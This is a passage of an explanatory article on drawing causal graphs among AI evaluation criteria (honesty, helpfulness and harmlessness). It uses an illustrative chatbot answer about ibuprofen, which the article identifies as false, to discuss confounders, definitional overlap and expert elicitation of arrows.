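# Causal graphs of AI safety evaluation criteria: drawing them from expert knowledge, testing them and using them

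## The criteria, the judges and what a causal graph says about them

A causal graph, a tool from statistics and computer science, shows dependencies between variables as arrows. In a causal graph of evaluation criteria, the variables are the properties on which people assess an AI system's outputs, such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers and researchers commonly score a single output on several of these criteria, then compare the scores or add them up. Because one feature of an output can change several scores together, the scores are often not separate pieces of evidence, although both practices treat them that way.

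Suppose a person who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen does not interact with blood-pressure medicines and that the person can take the full dose every day until the pain stops. Suppose also that the claim about interactions is false, and that weeks of daily use could raise the person's blood pressure and harm their kidneys. (The medical facts are illustrative, as are all the scores and counts in the worked examples below.) A judge, the person or language model that assigns the scores, gives the response 1 out of 5 for honesty, 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness.

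The response has only one failing, a false claim, although the score sheet seems to record three. If an editor replaces the false claim with a true one, adds the advice that follows from it (ask a pharmacist first) and keeps the tone and length the same, the scores might become 5, 4 and 5. Anyone who knew that the claim was false could have guessed the other two scores.

### Honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness

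*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Below, U (useful), T (truthful) and S (safe) stand for these three criteria.

A helpful system makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can. It asks for any details it needs and steers the user from an ill-informed request towards a better one. The definition adds "as long as this isn't harmful", so helpfulness already includes harmlessness.

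An honest system gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge. The ibuprofen answer fails this standard even if the chatbot did not aim to mislead anyone. Askell and colleagues give a second definition in an appendix, under which an honest assistant always tries to convey accurate information and avoid deceiving people, so a sincere mistake could still count as honest. The running example uses the first, stricter definition.

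A harmless system avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes appropriate care when its advice is sensitive or consequential. The ibuprofen answer lacks that care.

Nobody designed these criteria as independent measures. Askell and colleagues chose them because they are simple and memorable, and argued that honesty reduces in principle to the other two, since people value honesty and being misled is against their interests. They kept honesty on the list because it seemed distinct enough to deserve its own attention. Later researchers also do not all measure the same thing under the same name. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) collects definitions of helpfulness that range from fulfilling a user's request to reducing the effort of a person working beside a robot.

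### Who assigns the scores

The raters in the 2021 work saw two responses side by side and typically had to pick the more helpful and honest one, which merges two criteria into a single judgment. Many evaluators now use a rubric instead, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for one task or question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements.

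HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from the AI company OpenAI, uses the atomic form. Each item consists of a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note of whether the response met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). These finer items do not remove the dependence between scores. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might award 5 points for warning about the interaction and subtract 8 for claiming that none exists. The chatbot's false sentence would then lower its score by 13 points, since a response that denies the interaction can hardly also warn about it.

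Language models now do much of the judging. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to check 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. It also compared the judge with physicians on a sample of 3,000 responses. The judge's macro-F1, a measure of agreement that averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a maximum of 1, was .707. That agreement is useful, but a score can still differ considerably from the criterion it is supposed to measure. Much of the appeal of language-model judges is their low cost. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) puts human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand items and a language-model judge at $10 to $50, with the judge's scores correlating at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 with human labels. These are approximate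 ranges from earlier studies and vary a lot by task.

A judge can apply the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats the one-at-a-time mode as primary, in line with earlier advice on limiting halo, in which a judge's overall impression influences its scores on separate criteria. Correlated scores alone do not prove halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language-model judges' scores on different traits of an essay correlated at .48 to .79, and the study attributes such raw correlations mainly to real correlation between the abilities that the traits measure.

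Separate requests also don't remove overlap in the criteria themselves. *QA-LIGN* (2025) lists accuracy under helpfulness, avoidance of misinformation under harmlessness and truthfulness under honesty, so a judge who follows the list will mark the ibuprofen answer down under all three. The judge prompt in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) also puts misinformation under harmlessness. Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric requires criteria to form "mutually independent units", which looks optimistic given this overlap. Even if a judge assesses two criteria independently, answering each question without looking at the other, the answers can still be correlated.

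Some studies measure each criterion on a different dataset, which hides the dependence between criteria. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) measures honesty on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that includes many common misconceptions. It measures harmlessness on a set of human preferences between responses, and helpfulness on a third dataset with ratings from 0 to 4. Separate datasets suit its purpose of locating the parts of a model associated with each value, but measuring how T, U and S move together requires all three scores on the same responses.

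### Arrows, parents and common causes

One variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to different values changes the probabilities of the second's values. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, use this definition and represent the effects in a causal graph, where an arrow from X to Y stands for a direct effect of X on Y. X is then a parent of Y, and Y is a child of X. The arrows may not form a loop, so no variable can cause itself, either directly or through other variables. Anyone who leaves out an arrow assumes that the causal relationship is absent, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* points out.

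A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest economic prosperity as a possible cause of both. In the medical example, the difficulty of the question could be a confounder. Questions about drug interactions may be hard to answer truthfully and also leave more room for harm, whatever the answer.

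A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy because it supplied vitamin C, so vitamin C lies on the path from the fruit to the disease. Similarly, a chatbot's medical knowledge might affect its harmlessness through the truth of its claims.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it can make unrelated variables look related. For example, a developer might have 400 responses in which helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated: 100 have both qualities, 100 are only helpful, 100 are only harmless, and 100 are neither. The developer discards the last group, so whether a response is kept depends on both qualities. Among the 300 that remain, every unhelpful response is harmless, but only half of the helpful ones are. The filter has created an apparent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

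A graph built from these pieces is an account of how the data came about. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* notes that such an account implies which variables should be independent, with or without controlling for a third, and researchers can check these implications against data.

### Seeing a high score and setting one

An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest of the system react. The editor who replaced the false claim about ibuprofen intervened on honesty. Changing the 1 on the score sheet to a 5 would also be an intervention, but on the score, and the response would be as dangerous as before.

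To see why the difference between observing and intervening matters, take three variables: the kind of question (Q, routine or risky), honesty (T, high or low) and harmlessness (S, high or low). Assume that Q affects both T and S, that T affects S, and that nothing else is a common cause of T and S. A judge scores 1,000 responses:

| Question | Honesty | Responses | Of these, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
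| Routine | High | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Routine | Low | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Risky | High | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Risky | Low | 400 | 160 (40%) |

Of the 500 responses with high honesty, 410 (82%) are harmless, compared with 240 (48%) of the 500 with low honesty, a gap of 34 percentage points. These figures alone don't show that a system made fully honest would be harmless 82% of the time.

It would not be. High-honesty responses mostly answer routine questions, which are safer to begin with. Editing every response to make it honest leaves the questions as they were, half routine and half risky. The two calculations use the same rates of harmlessness and weight them differently:

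P(S high | T high) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(S high | do(T high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The notation "do(T high)", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone has set honesty to high. Setting it to low everywhere would give 0.60. The effect of honesty on harmlessness is therefore 10 points, and the other 24 points of the observed gap come from the kind of question.

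The table alone does not justify this calculation. The same 1,000 responses could result if the arrow between honesty and harmlessness ran the other way, perhaps because a cautious system declines to make claims that it cannot support. Setting honesty to high would then leave harmlessness at its present 65%. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains to anthropologists that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations, which is why drawing the arrows requires knowledge of the subject.

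### What goes wrong without a model of the dependencies

The most common problem is double counting. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that developers who train models on rubric scores often combine them into a weighted sum, which treats each criterion as an independent source of value. With equal weights, the corrected ibuprofen answer totals 14 and the false one totals 4. A third answer, accurate and safe but so rambling that it earns only 2 for helpfulness, totals 12. So the false claim lowers the total by 10 points and the rambling lowers it by 2. Perhaps a dangerous falsehood deserves five times the penalty for rambling, or fifty times, but nobody chose the factor of five, which came from the overlap between the criteria.

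Trade-offs are easy to misread even without a filter like the developer's. Askell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for help building a bomb to use against others. Helpfulness to that person conflicts with harmlessness to everyone else. In the ibuprofen case, the two criteria improve together. A test set that mixes both kinds of request could show almost no correlation between U and S. An evaluator might then conclude that they are unrelated, when they are strongly related in opposite directions within the two kinds of request.

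Trying to improve one criterion can also have side effects on others. Commey describes a hypothetical team that rewrites the instructions of a document-search assistant to stress helpfulness. The assistant then answers confidently even when the documents don't support an answer, and a team that checked only helpfulness might well ship that version. In Commey's small experiment, adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut one model's passes on tests of citation and content from 26 out of 30 to 9, whereas stronger instructions about output format improved results on a data-extraction task. The experiment compared tasks and did not measure T, U and S on the same responses, so it supports the worry about side effects only indirectly.

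### Existing work

No validated causal graph of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness appears to exist in the preprint literature up to autumn 2026. The closest work is probably *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), which describes a way to build a causal graph of language models' values. Researchers steer a model in different ways, give it a questionnaire each time, convert its answers into a score for each value, and run an algorithm that infers the graph's arrows from statistical patterns in the scores. The variables in this graph describe a model's general leanings, but an evaluation needs variables that describe particular responses. The method also doesn't use expert judgment to draw the arrows.

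Experts drew the graph in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026). Two of them independently proposed the parents of the outcome that a deployed classifier predicts. Their agreement on which arrows to include was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement does not show that the arrows are correct, and a classifier's outcome is a different kind of thing from a criterion such as honesty. Other causal work concerns the judges. *VoirDire* (2026) changes input features that should not affect the scores of language-model judges and measures how far those scores shift, in order to combine several judges more reliably.

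Graphs over rubric criteria also exist, but their arrows represent scoring rules rather than causal effects. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, use arrows to route scores through a fixed calculation. Lv and colleagues use them to set conditions on credit and penalties. For example, a penalty for omitting a disclaimer about medical uncertainty should apply mainly when a response gives clinical advice. This rule can be sensible whether or not giving clinical advice affects how often a chatbot adds disclaimers.

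## Deciding what the variables and arrows stand for

An arrow can stand for a scoring rule or a causal effect, so anyone who draws a graph of criteria has to decide what each variable measures and what each arrow means. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables the researcher uses. For honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness (T, U and S), the first problem is deciding what "honesty" means.

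### Four things that "honesty" can mean

Honesty can be a training objective, meaning the reward that a developer gives the model for honest answers, or a general tendency of the model, such as the share of its answers that contain no false claims. It can also be a property of a single response, such as whether its claims about ibuprofen are true, or the score that a judge gives that response. Each of these influences the next, but any of the links can fail. A developer might reward honesty and end up with a model that only sounds careful, and a judge might give a false answer 5 out of 5 for honesty.

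An arrow between two criteria can be correct at one of these levels and wrong at another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug interactions. Eighty answers are true and harmless, and the other 20 each contain a false claim that puts someone at risk. Correcting the false claims makes all 100 answers harmless, so there is an arrow from T to S at the level of the response.

To make the model more honest, the developer trains it to assert only what it is sure of. It now answers 60 of the questions truthfully and declines the other 40. Of the 40 users who get no answer, 20 needed a warning and take the tablets without one. If the evaluator counts a missing warning as a harm, the model's honesty has risen from 80% to 100% while its harmlessness is still 80%. At the level of the model, this way of increasing honesty had no effect on harmlessness. Teaching the model more pharmacology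 might have raised both to 100%.

Medical researchers had the same difficulty with cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that they once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so an arrow from the total to heart disease cannot summarise their opposing effects.

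Mixing up levels can also make compatible findings look contradictory. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. It cites a 2024 paper, also with Huang as first author, that found a positive correlation between the two. It also cites a 2023 paper by Qi and others, which showed that further training can weaken a model's harmlessness even when nobody intends it to. A correlation is a different quantity from the effect of a training step, so both findings could easily be true.

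The response is usually the best level for evaluating outputs, because the judge reads it and an editor can change it. The scores then need variables separate from the criteria. A graph of model tendencies suits a developer choosing between training methods, but its arrows need separate evidence.

### Five reasons why two criteria move together

Even at a single level, two criteria can depend on each other for different reasons, and only some of those reasons justify an arrow between them.

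| Reason | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional: the meanings overlap | The rubric counts misinformation under both honesty and harmlessness | Reword one criterion and leave the responses alone. The link weakens. |
| Licensing: credit on one criterion counts only if another is met | Points for brevity count only if the answer is correct | Keep every verdict and change the scoring rule. Only the total changes. |
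| Causal: changing one changes the other | A false claim leads a reader to take a dangerous dose | Correct the claim and leave the rest of the response alone. The risk to the reader falls. |
| Common cause: something else changes both | Hard questions produce more errors and also carry more risk | Compare responses to equally hard questions. The link weakens or disappears. |
| Judge: the scoring creates the link | A fluent answer impresses the judge, who marks it up on everything (halo) | Give each criterion to a different judge. The link between the scores weakens. |

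These tests can mislead. Different judges may share the same weakness for fluent prose, and comparing equally hard questions controls for difficulty but not for other common causes. Several of the reasons can also apply to the same pair of criteria. Still, each test changes something different (the wording, the scoring rule, the response, the mix of questions or the judge), which helps to tell the reasons apart. A licensing relation doesn't belong in the causal graph, because it concerns how much a verdict is worth and not how the response came to deserve it.

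The hardest distinction is between definitional and causal links. If "harmless" means, among other things, "free of misinformation", then removing the false claim about ibuprofen makes the response more harmless by definition. If "harmless" means that the reader is unlikely to get hurt, the link depends on events in the world. The person has to read the claim, believe it, and take the tablets for weeks, and a pharmacist could interrupt that sequence by noticing the combination at the till. A definitional link has no such intermediate steps, so when an expert can name a step at which the influence might fail, the link is probably causal, at least in part.

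### Refusals as a common cause

Refusals show how two criteria can pull against each other without an arrow between them. Suppose a model receives 200 questions about medicines and declines half of them. The judge sorts the responses as follows:

| | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and harmful | Unhelpful and harmless | Unhelpful and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refusals | 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
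| 100 answers | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The few helpful refusals direct the person to someone who can help, and the harmful refusals leave out an urgent warning. Across all 200 responses, 49 of the 90 helpful ones are harmless (54%), compared with 91 of the 110 unhelpful ones (83%). Helpfulness seems to lower the chance that a response is harmless by 28 percentage points.

Within each row, helpfulness and harmlessness are uncorrelated. Helpful and unhelpful refusals are both harmless 90% of the time, and helpful and unhelpful answers are both harmless 50% of the time. The decision to refuse lowers U and raises S, which accounts for the whole correlation. A developer who took the correlation for an arrow from U to S might make the model's answers vaguer to try to make them safer, but this would make them less helpful and no safer.

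Other requests need a different graph. When somebody wants to build a bomb, a clear answer does more damage than a muddled one, so U affects S even among responses that comply. Refusing can also cause harm, which makes the arrow from refusal to harmlessness negative. Huang and colleagues describe people who talk to a chatbot during mania or psychosis, when a refusal to respond can worsen their symptoms just as harmful information can.

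Judges who define helpfulness differently would also find different correlations between U and S in the same responses. A judge who follows the 2021 definition, which excludes harmful help, need not mark down a refusal to help build a bomb, but one who takes helpfulness to mean giving users what they want will mark it down heavily.

Honesty is hard to score when a model refuses to answer. A model that simply declines a question about ibuprofen makes no claim about the drug, so a high honesty score means little, and an evaluator may want to count that score only when the model answers. But a model that refuses by claiming to have no information about the drug, when it has plenty, has said something false about itself.

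### Do the criteria reduce to one another?

Askell and colleagues argue that the three criteria may not be separate even in principle. They treat a helpful assistant as one that tries to do what is in people's best interests, and they relate helpfulness to harmlessness through two conditions: (a) being harmed is never in a person's best interest, and (b) failing to do something that is in a person's best interest always harms them. Under (a), a fully helpful assistant is also harmless, because harming people cannot serve their best interests. Under (b), a fully harmless assistant is also helpful, because withholding a benefit is a harm. Askell and colleagues still list the two criteria separately because they find it easier in practice to tell active harm apart from a withheld benefit.

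Condition (b) is very strong. If every withheld benefit were a harm, the rambling answer about ibuprofen, which was accurate and safe but scored only 2 for helpfulness, could not have scored 5 for harmlessness. Anyone who finds those scores reasonable therefore rejects condition (b). A weaker, more plausible version counts a withheld benefit as a harm only when the stakes are high, as with the missing drug warnings. Under that version, the criteria would overlap but not be the same.

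The argument that honesty reduces to the other two criteria does not work in reverse. Askell and colleagues allow that people might value honesty for its effects or for its own sake. Either suits their purpose, but the difference matters for a causal graph. Suppose the person with the sore back believes the false claim about ibuprofen but then decides to use a hot-water bottle instead. If honesty matters only for its effects, the falsehood did no harm, and the link between T and S is causal because it depends on what the person does next. If people have an interest in not being misled, the falsehood harmed the person as soon as they believed it, and at least part of the link is definitional.

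Honesty can be a separate variable from its effects even if it is valuable only for those effects. Seat belts, for example, are valuable only because they prevent injuries, but seat belt use and injuries are still separate variables. Askell and colleagues' argument is about why people want honesty, so an evaluator can accept it and still draw an arrow from T to S.

The reduction also applies more easily to one person than to several. When an honest remark may hurt someone's feelings, Askell and colleagues regard the conflict between honesty and harmlessness as superficial if all the criteria come down to that person's interests. The conflict between a would-be bomber and the victims remains, because helpfulness to one person and harmlessness to another are different quantities however they are defined. Anyone drawing a graph that includes such requests should specify whose interests U and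 S refer to.

Askell and colleagues considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They note that a system without this quality is less helpful and more harmful, so as a variable it would have overlapped with the others.

### Why a definition cannot be an arrow

A causal arrow between two variables makes sense only if the two can change separately. Philosophers call this requirement independent fixability. Variables meet it when logic and their definitions allow every combination of their values, even if causes make some combinations very rare.

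Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, illustrate the problem with cholesterol. If total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. An ordinary causal model allows interventions on all its variables at once, so it cannot contain all three. Adding a common cause doesn't solve the problem. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of a person's day, divided among four activities that must add up to 24 hours. A graph with the person's decision as a common cause of all four would still suggest that someone could set each activity to 7 hours, which makes 28.

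The 2021 definition of helpfulness creates a similar restriction. Read strictly, it doesn't allow a response to be both helpful and harmful. If an editor adds a dangerous tip to a helpful answer, S falls and U must fall too. The fall in U follows from the wording of the definition, so no experiment is needed to confirm it, and deleting a few words from the definition would remove it. It could still be mistaken for a powerful effect of harmlessness on helpfulness.

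Beckers and colleagues suggest keeping such restrictions in the model as constraints, alongside the causal arrows. To change a total, the modeller must then state which component changes with it. For example, raising total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed means raising LDL. For evaluation criteria, a constraint might be that U cannot be high when S is low. Anyone using the graph can then see which part of a change in U comes from the definition.

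Measuring an effect requires more than separate variables. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* sets out the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on X to measure its effect on Y. The intervention must override the other causes of X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to any other cause of Y. The correction of the ibuprofen answer breaks the second condition. When the editor replaced the false claim, they also added advice to ask a pharmacist, which could make the response safer by itself. The rise in harmlessness from 1 to 5 is therefore the effect of both changes. To isolate the effect of honesty, the editor would have to correct the claim without adding the advice.

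Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that a property can be a cause even though it depends on more basic properties, and that arguments to the contrary are mistaken about what a fair test should hold fixed. On this view, honesty can be a cause as well as the words, even though an editor cannot make a false claim true without changing the words or the facts. An experimenter testing the effect of honesty should therefore hold the tone, length and advice fixed, but not the words that make the claim false.

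### When changing honesty has no single effect

Even when a variable can be changed separately from the outcome, the effect of changing it may be unclear because there is more than one way to change it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a change ambiguous in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented population, LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. About 48% of this population has heart disease, calculated from their figures. Setting total cholesterol to medium lowers the probability of heart disease to 10% if it is done by raising HDL and lowering LDL, but raises it to 80% if it is done by lowering HDL and raising LDL.

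Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would return a single figure that depended on how the researchers happened to change cholesterol. They consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell". A researcher with some idea of how people usually change the variable could also weight the possibilities. For one version of the cholesterol example, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that an arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease, in either direction, does not give a valid model, although the two are correlated.

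Honesty also combines several things. Huang and colleagues distinguish epistemic honesty, which concerns admitting the limits of one's knowledge, from interactive honesty, which includes staying objective and not telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what happens to S if the honesty of the ibuprofen answer rises from 1 to 3. One editor corrects the claim but leaves its overconfident tone, while another leaves the false claim and adds "I am not sure about this". A judge might reasonably give both versions 3 for honesty. The first might score 4 for harmlessness, because the reader now knows about the interaction, and the second only 2. The effect of honesty on harmlessness then depends on which edit was made, so the graph needs separate variables for accuracy and expressed confidence.

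A composite variable doesn't always need to be split. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so its probability is .3 however the medium level is reached. The effect of total cholesterol is then clear without splitting it. Dong adds that a variable may be unsuitable for studying heart disease but suitable for studying another outcome. Similarly, a chatbot's honesty might have a clear effect on whether users trust it but an unclear effect on whether they come to harm. Experts can check whether a criterion's effect is clear by listing the realistic ways to raise it and asking whether each would have about the same effect on the outcome.

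### Do narrower definitions solve the problem?

Someone who wants to keep all three criteria in the graph can reply that the overlaps come from loose wording. Let T be high if every factual claim in a response is true. Let U be high if the response would do what the person asked, supposing its claims were true. Let S be high if nobody is likely to get hurt because of the response. Each of the eight combinations now has an example:

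| T | U | S | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Warns about the interaction and suggests asking a pharmacist |
| High | High | Low | Gives accurate instructions to someone who plans to poison a neighbour |
| High | Low | High | Recounts the history of ibuprofen correctly and ignores the question |
| High | Low | Low | Ignores the question and gives out another patient's address |
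| Low | High | High | Gives the right warning but the wrong year for ibuprofen's discovery |
| Low | High | Low | Claims that there is no interaction, as the chatbot did |
| Low | Low | High | Gets the history of ibuprofen wrong and ignores the question |
| Low | Low | Low | Ignores the sore back and falsely claims that doubling the blood-pressure tablets is safe |

Filling in such a table is an easy way to test whether the definitions keep the criteria separate. If nobody can think of a response for one of the rows, either the definitions still overlap or the requests are too narrow. The second row, for example, needed a different request from the one about the sore back.

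The reply works, but it counts the chatbot's false answer as helpful because it was direct and would have been useful if true, and few patients would agree. The narrow definition also means that correcting a claim cannot change U, because U already assumes that the claims are true. An evaluator who wants to know whether honesty makes responses more helpful therefore needs another definition, such as whether the person makes a sound decision about the tablets. That outcome is distinct from the truth of the response, since people can ignore good advice or see through bad advice, but the truth can plausibly affect it.

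Narrower definitions make the variables separate again, but the evaluator has to choose those definitions with the intended arrows in mind. A report of the results can still include helpfulness in the broader, everyday sense, as a summary calculated from the narrower variables.

### Importance is not causal order

Developers also rank criteria by importance, and the ranking can look like a causal graph. Huang and colleagues propose a "priority order", which sets the relative importance and "execution sequence" of the three criteria according to the situation. In education, they put harmlessness first and helpfulness next, with honesty about the system's abilities as a foundation. In creative work, they put helpfulness first and honesty second, with harmlessness setting the limits. The order can change within a task. A financial adviser's system might stress helpfulness while a client explores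 goals, then honesty about risks once the client invests.

A priority order ranks criteria by which a developer should keep when they conflict, while a causal order describes which criteria change when another one does. If a school adopts a chatbot built for novelists, harmlessness may move to the top of the priority order, but the new priorities alone don't change whether a false claim about medicine can hurt a reader. The size of the effect may change because the readers are different, since schoolchildren might be more inclined to believe the claim. The two orders can even be opposite. A hospital may care most about harmlessness, which comes last in the causal order in the ibuprofen example, after the truth of the claim.

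In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney separated fundamental objectives, which people care about for their own sake in a given decision, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. Asking why each objective is important helps to tell them apart. The link from a means objective to the objective it serves rests on a causal belief, so it is a candidate for an arrow. Dividing a fundamental objective into parts, such as harmlessness into harm to the user and harm to others, is a matter of definition rather than cause.

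An expert might say that the claim about ibuprofen should be true because the person will act on it. Honesty is then a means to harmlessness, so the graph should have an arrow from T to S, and adding separate points for honesty to the total would count the same harm twice. Another expert might say that nobody should be misled about their own treatment, whatever they do next. Honesty is then a fundamental objective and should get its own points. If an expert gives both answers, as many people would, the graph should include the arrow and the score sheet should include a weight for honesty, but that weight should cover only the wrong of misleading someone, not the damage to their kidneys.

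## Drawing the graph from expert knowledge

No standard procedure appears to exist for deciding which arrows belong in a graph of evaluation criteria, but work in credit, medicine and engineering suggests a workable order of steps. Experts first agree on the graph's purpose and define each variable. Working separately, they then decide whether an arrow belongs between each pair of variables and write down their reasons. They compare answers, settle disputes, remove any loops and freeze a version of the graph, ideally before anyone has seen the scores.

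### Purpose and variables

The graph's purpose determines which variables it should include. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot wants to know whether correcting its false claims would make its answers safer. The graph should include honesty (T), harmlessness (S) and any common cause of both, such as the kind of question (Q), which accounted for 24 of the 34 percentage points in the earlier example. If the developer also wants to know how a false claim leads to harm, the graph should include helpfulness (U), because the claim may cause harm only if the reader first makes a bad decision.

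Each variable needs a definition that a judge can apply to a single response. T and S can keep their earlier narrow definitions, and U can be defined as high if a typical reader would make a sound decision about the tablets. Q is risky if the person asking takes other medicines, and routine otherwise. A short trial can test these definitions. If two pharmacists score the same 20 responses and often disagree about U, experts who answer questions about U will probably interpret it differently too.

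### A question about each pair

Experts can judge whether T affects S by answering a question about an intervention: if an editor changed T from low to high and left the other listed variables alone, would S change for at least some responses? Asking whether honesty and harmlessness are related is not enough, because experts could also say yes if the two had overlapping definitions or a common cause.

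The condition about the other variables separates direct effects from indirect ones, so whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are on the list. If false claims hurt readers only by influencing their decisions, there is no arrow from T to S while U is in the graph, but there would be one if the experts removed U.

Four variables make 12 ordered pairs. The question comes before the response, so nothing in the response can affect it, which leaves nine pairs to ask about. An illustrative record might look like this:

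| Pair | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q → T | Arrow | Drug interactions are harder to get right than routine facts |
| Q → U | Arrow | People who take several medicines face a harder decision |
| Q → S | Arrow | The same mistake does more damage to someone who takes other medicines |
| T → U | Arrow | Readers act on claims that they believe |
| U → S | Arrow | An unsound decision can mean weeks of a harmful dose |
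| T → S | Disputed | One expert says that false claims do harm only through the reader's decision. Another says that readers also repeat them to relatives. |
| U → T, S → T, S → U | No arrow | The response comes first, then the decision, then any harm |

The reasons help catch mistakes. If an expert's reason for drawing T → S were that misinformation is a kind of harm, the link would be true by definition, and the experts should reword S instead of drawing the arrow. Missing arrows need reasons too. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* that experts find it easier to list the relations they know than to rule out all the others. Without a reason, a missing arrow could mean either that the experts rejected it or that nobody asked them about it.

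The number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. *A strategic framework for identifying the critical factors of 4G technology diffusion* (Sabzian, Gharib and colleagues, 2018) examined 29 factors behind the slow spread of 4G phone networks in Iran, which took 841 questions and six sessions with experts. With a list that long, it makes sense to put the variables in time order first, because that rules out up to half of the pairs.

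### Measuring agreement

Experts should answer separately, since the first person to speak in a meeting can easily sway the others. They can then measure how much they agree. The percentage of identical answers is a poor measure when most pairs of criteria have no arrow between them, because two experts who each draw only a few arrows will agree on most pairs by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Suppose two experts consider the 20 ordered pairs among five variables. They both draw an arrow for five pairs, both leave out 13, and disagree about two. They agree on 90% of the pairs, but given how often they draw arrows, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 43%. Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement:

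1 − 0.10 / 0.43 = 0.77

Alpha is not very informative for a graph of just T, U and S, because there are only six ordered pairs and a single disagreement can lower alpha from 1 to about 0.69. Listing the disputed pairs is more useful.

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, two experts studying a model that approves or rejects loans agreed on the arrows with an alpha of 0.81. They also labelled each arrow as admissible or inadmissible, with an alpha of 0.74. For example, gender might affect a decision through an applicant's debts, which a lender may consider, or directly, which would be discrimination. The lower agreement on labels is not surprising, since admissibility depends on law and fairness as well as on facts. The simulated applicants had only a handful of variables, so both figures probably rest on few judgements.

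### Disputes, loops and a fixed version

The loan experts settled their disagreements by consulting guidance from supervisors and published work on fairness. For the chatbot, a drug reference could settle whether ibuprofen interacts with a given tablet, but finding out whether readers repeat false claims to their relatives would take interviews or an experiment. Until that is done, the experts can keep two versions of the graph and check whether the developer's conclusion is the same under both.

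Some disputes end once the experts notice that they are talking about different things, such as a model and its responses. For example, an expert might propose an arrow from S to T because cautious chatbots make fewer doubtful claims. But caution is a property of the model that affects both the truth and the safety of a response, so it belongs in the graph as a separate variable with arrows to T and S.

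Loops often arise because a variable changes over time. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked language models to draw graphs for a study of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. One graph had arrows in both directions between statin use and cholesterol. Both arrows can be right because high cholesterol leads a doctor to prescribe a statin, which then lowers cholesterol. Aziz and Brookhart note that the graph should have used a separate variable for each point in time. Similarly, an honest answer can change what a user asks next, which affects how honest the next answer is. Using a separate honesty variable for each answer removes this loop.

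Combining opinions can also create a loop that no expert proposed. Suppose three experts put the criteria in these causal orders:

- Expert A: T, U, S
- Expert B: U, S, T
- Expert C: S, T, U

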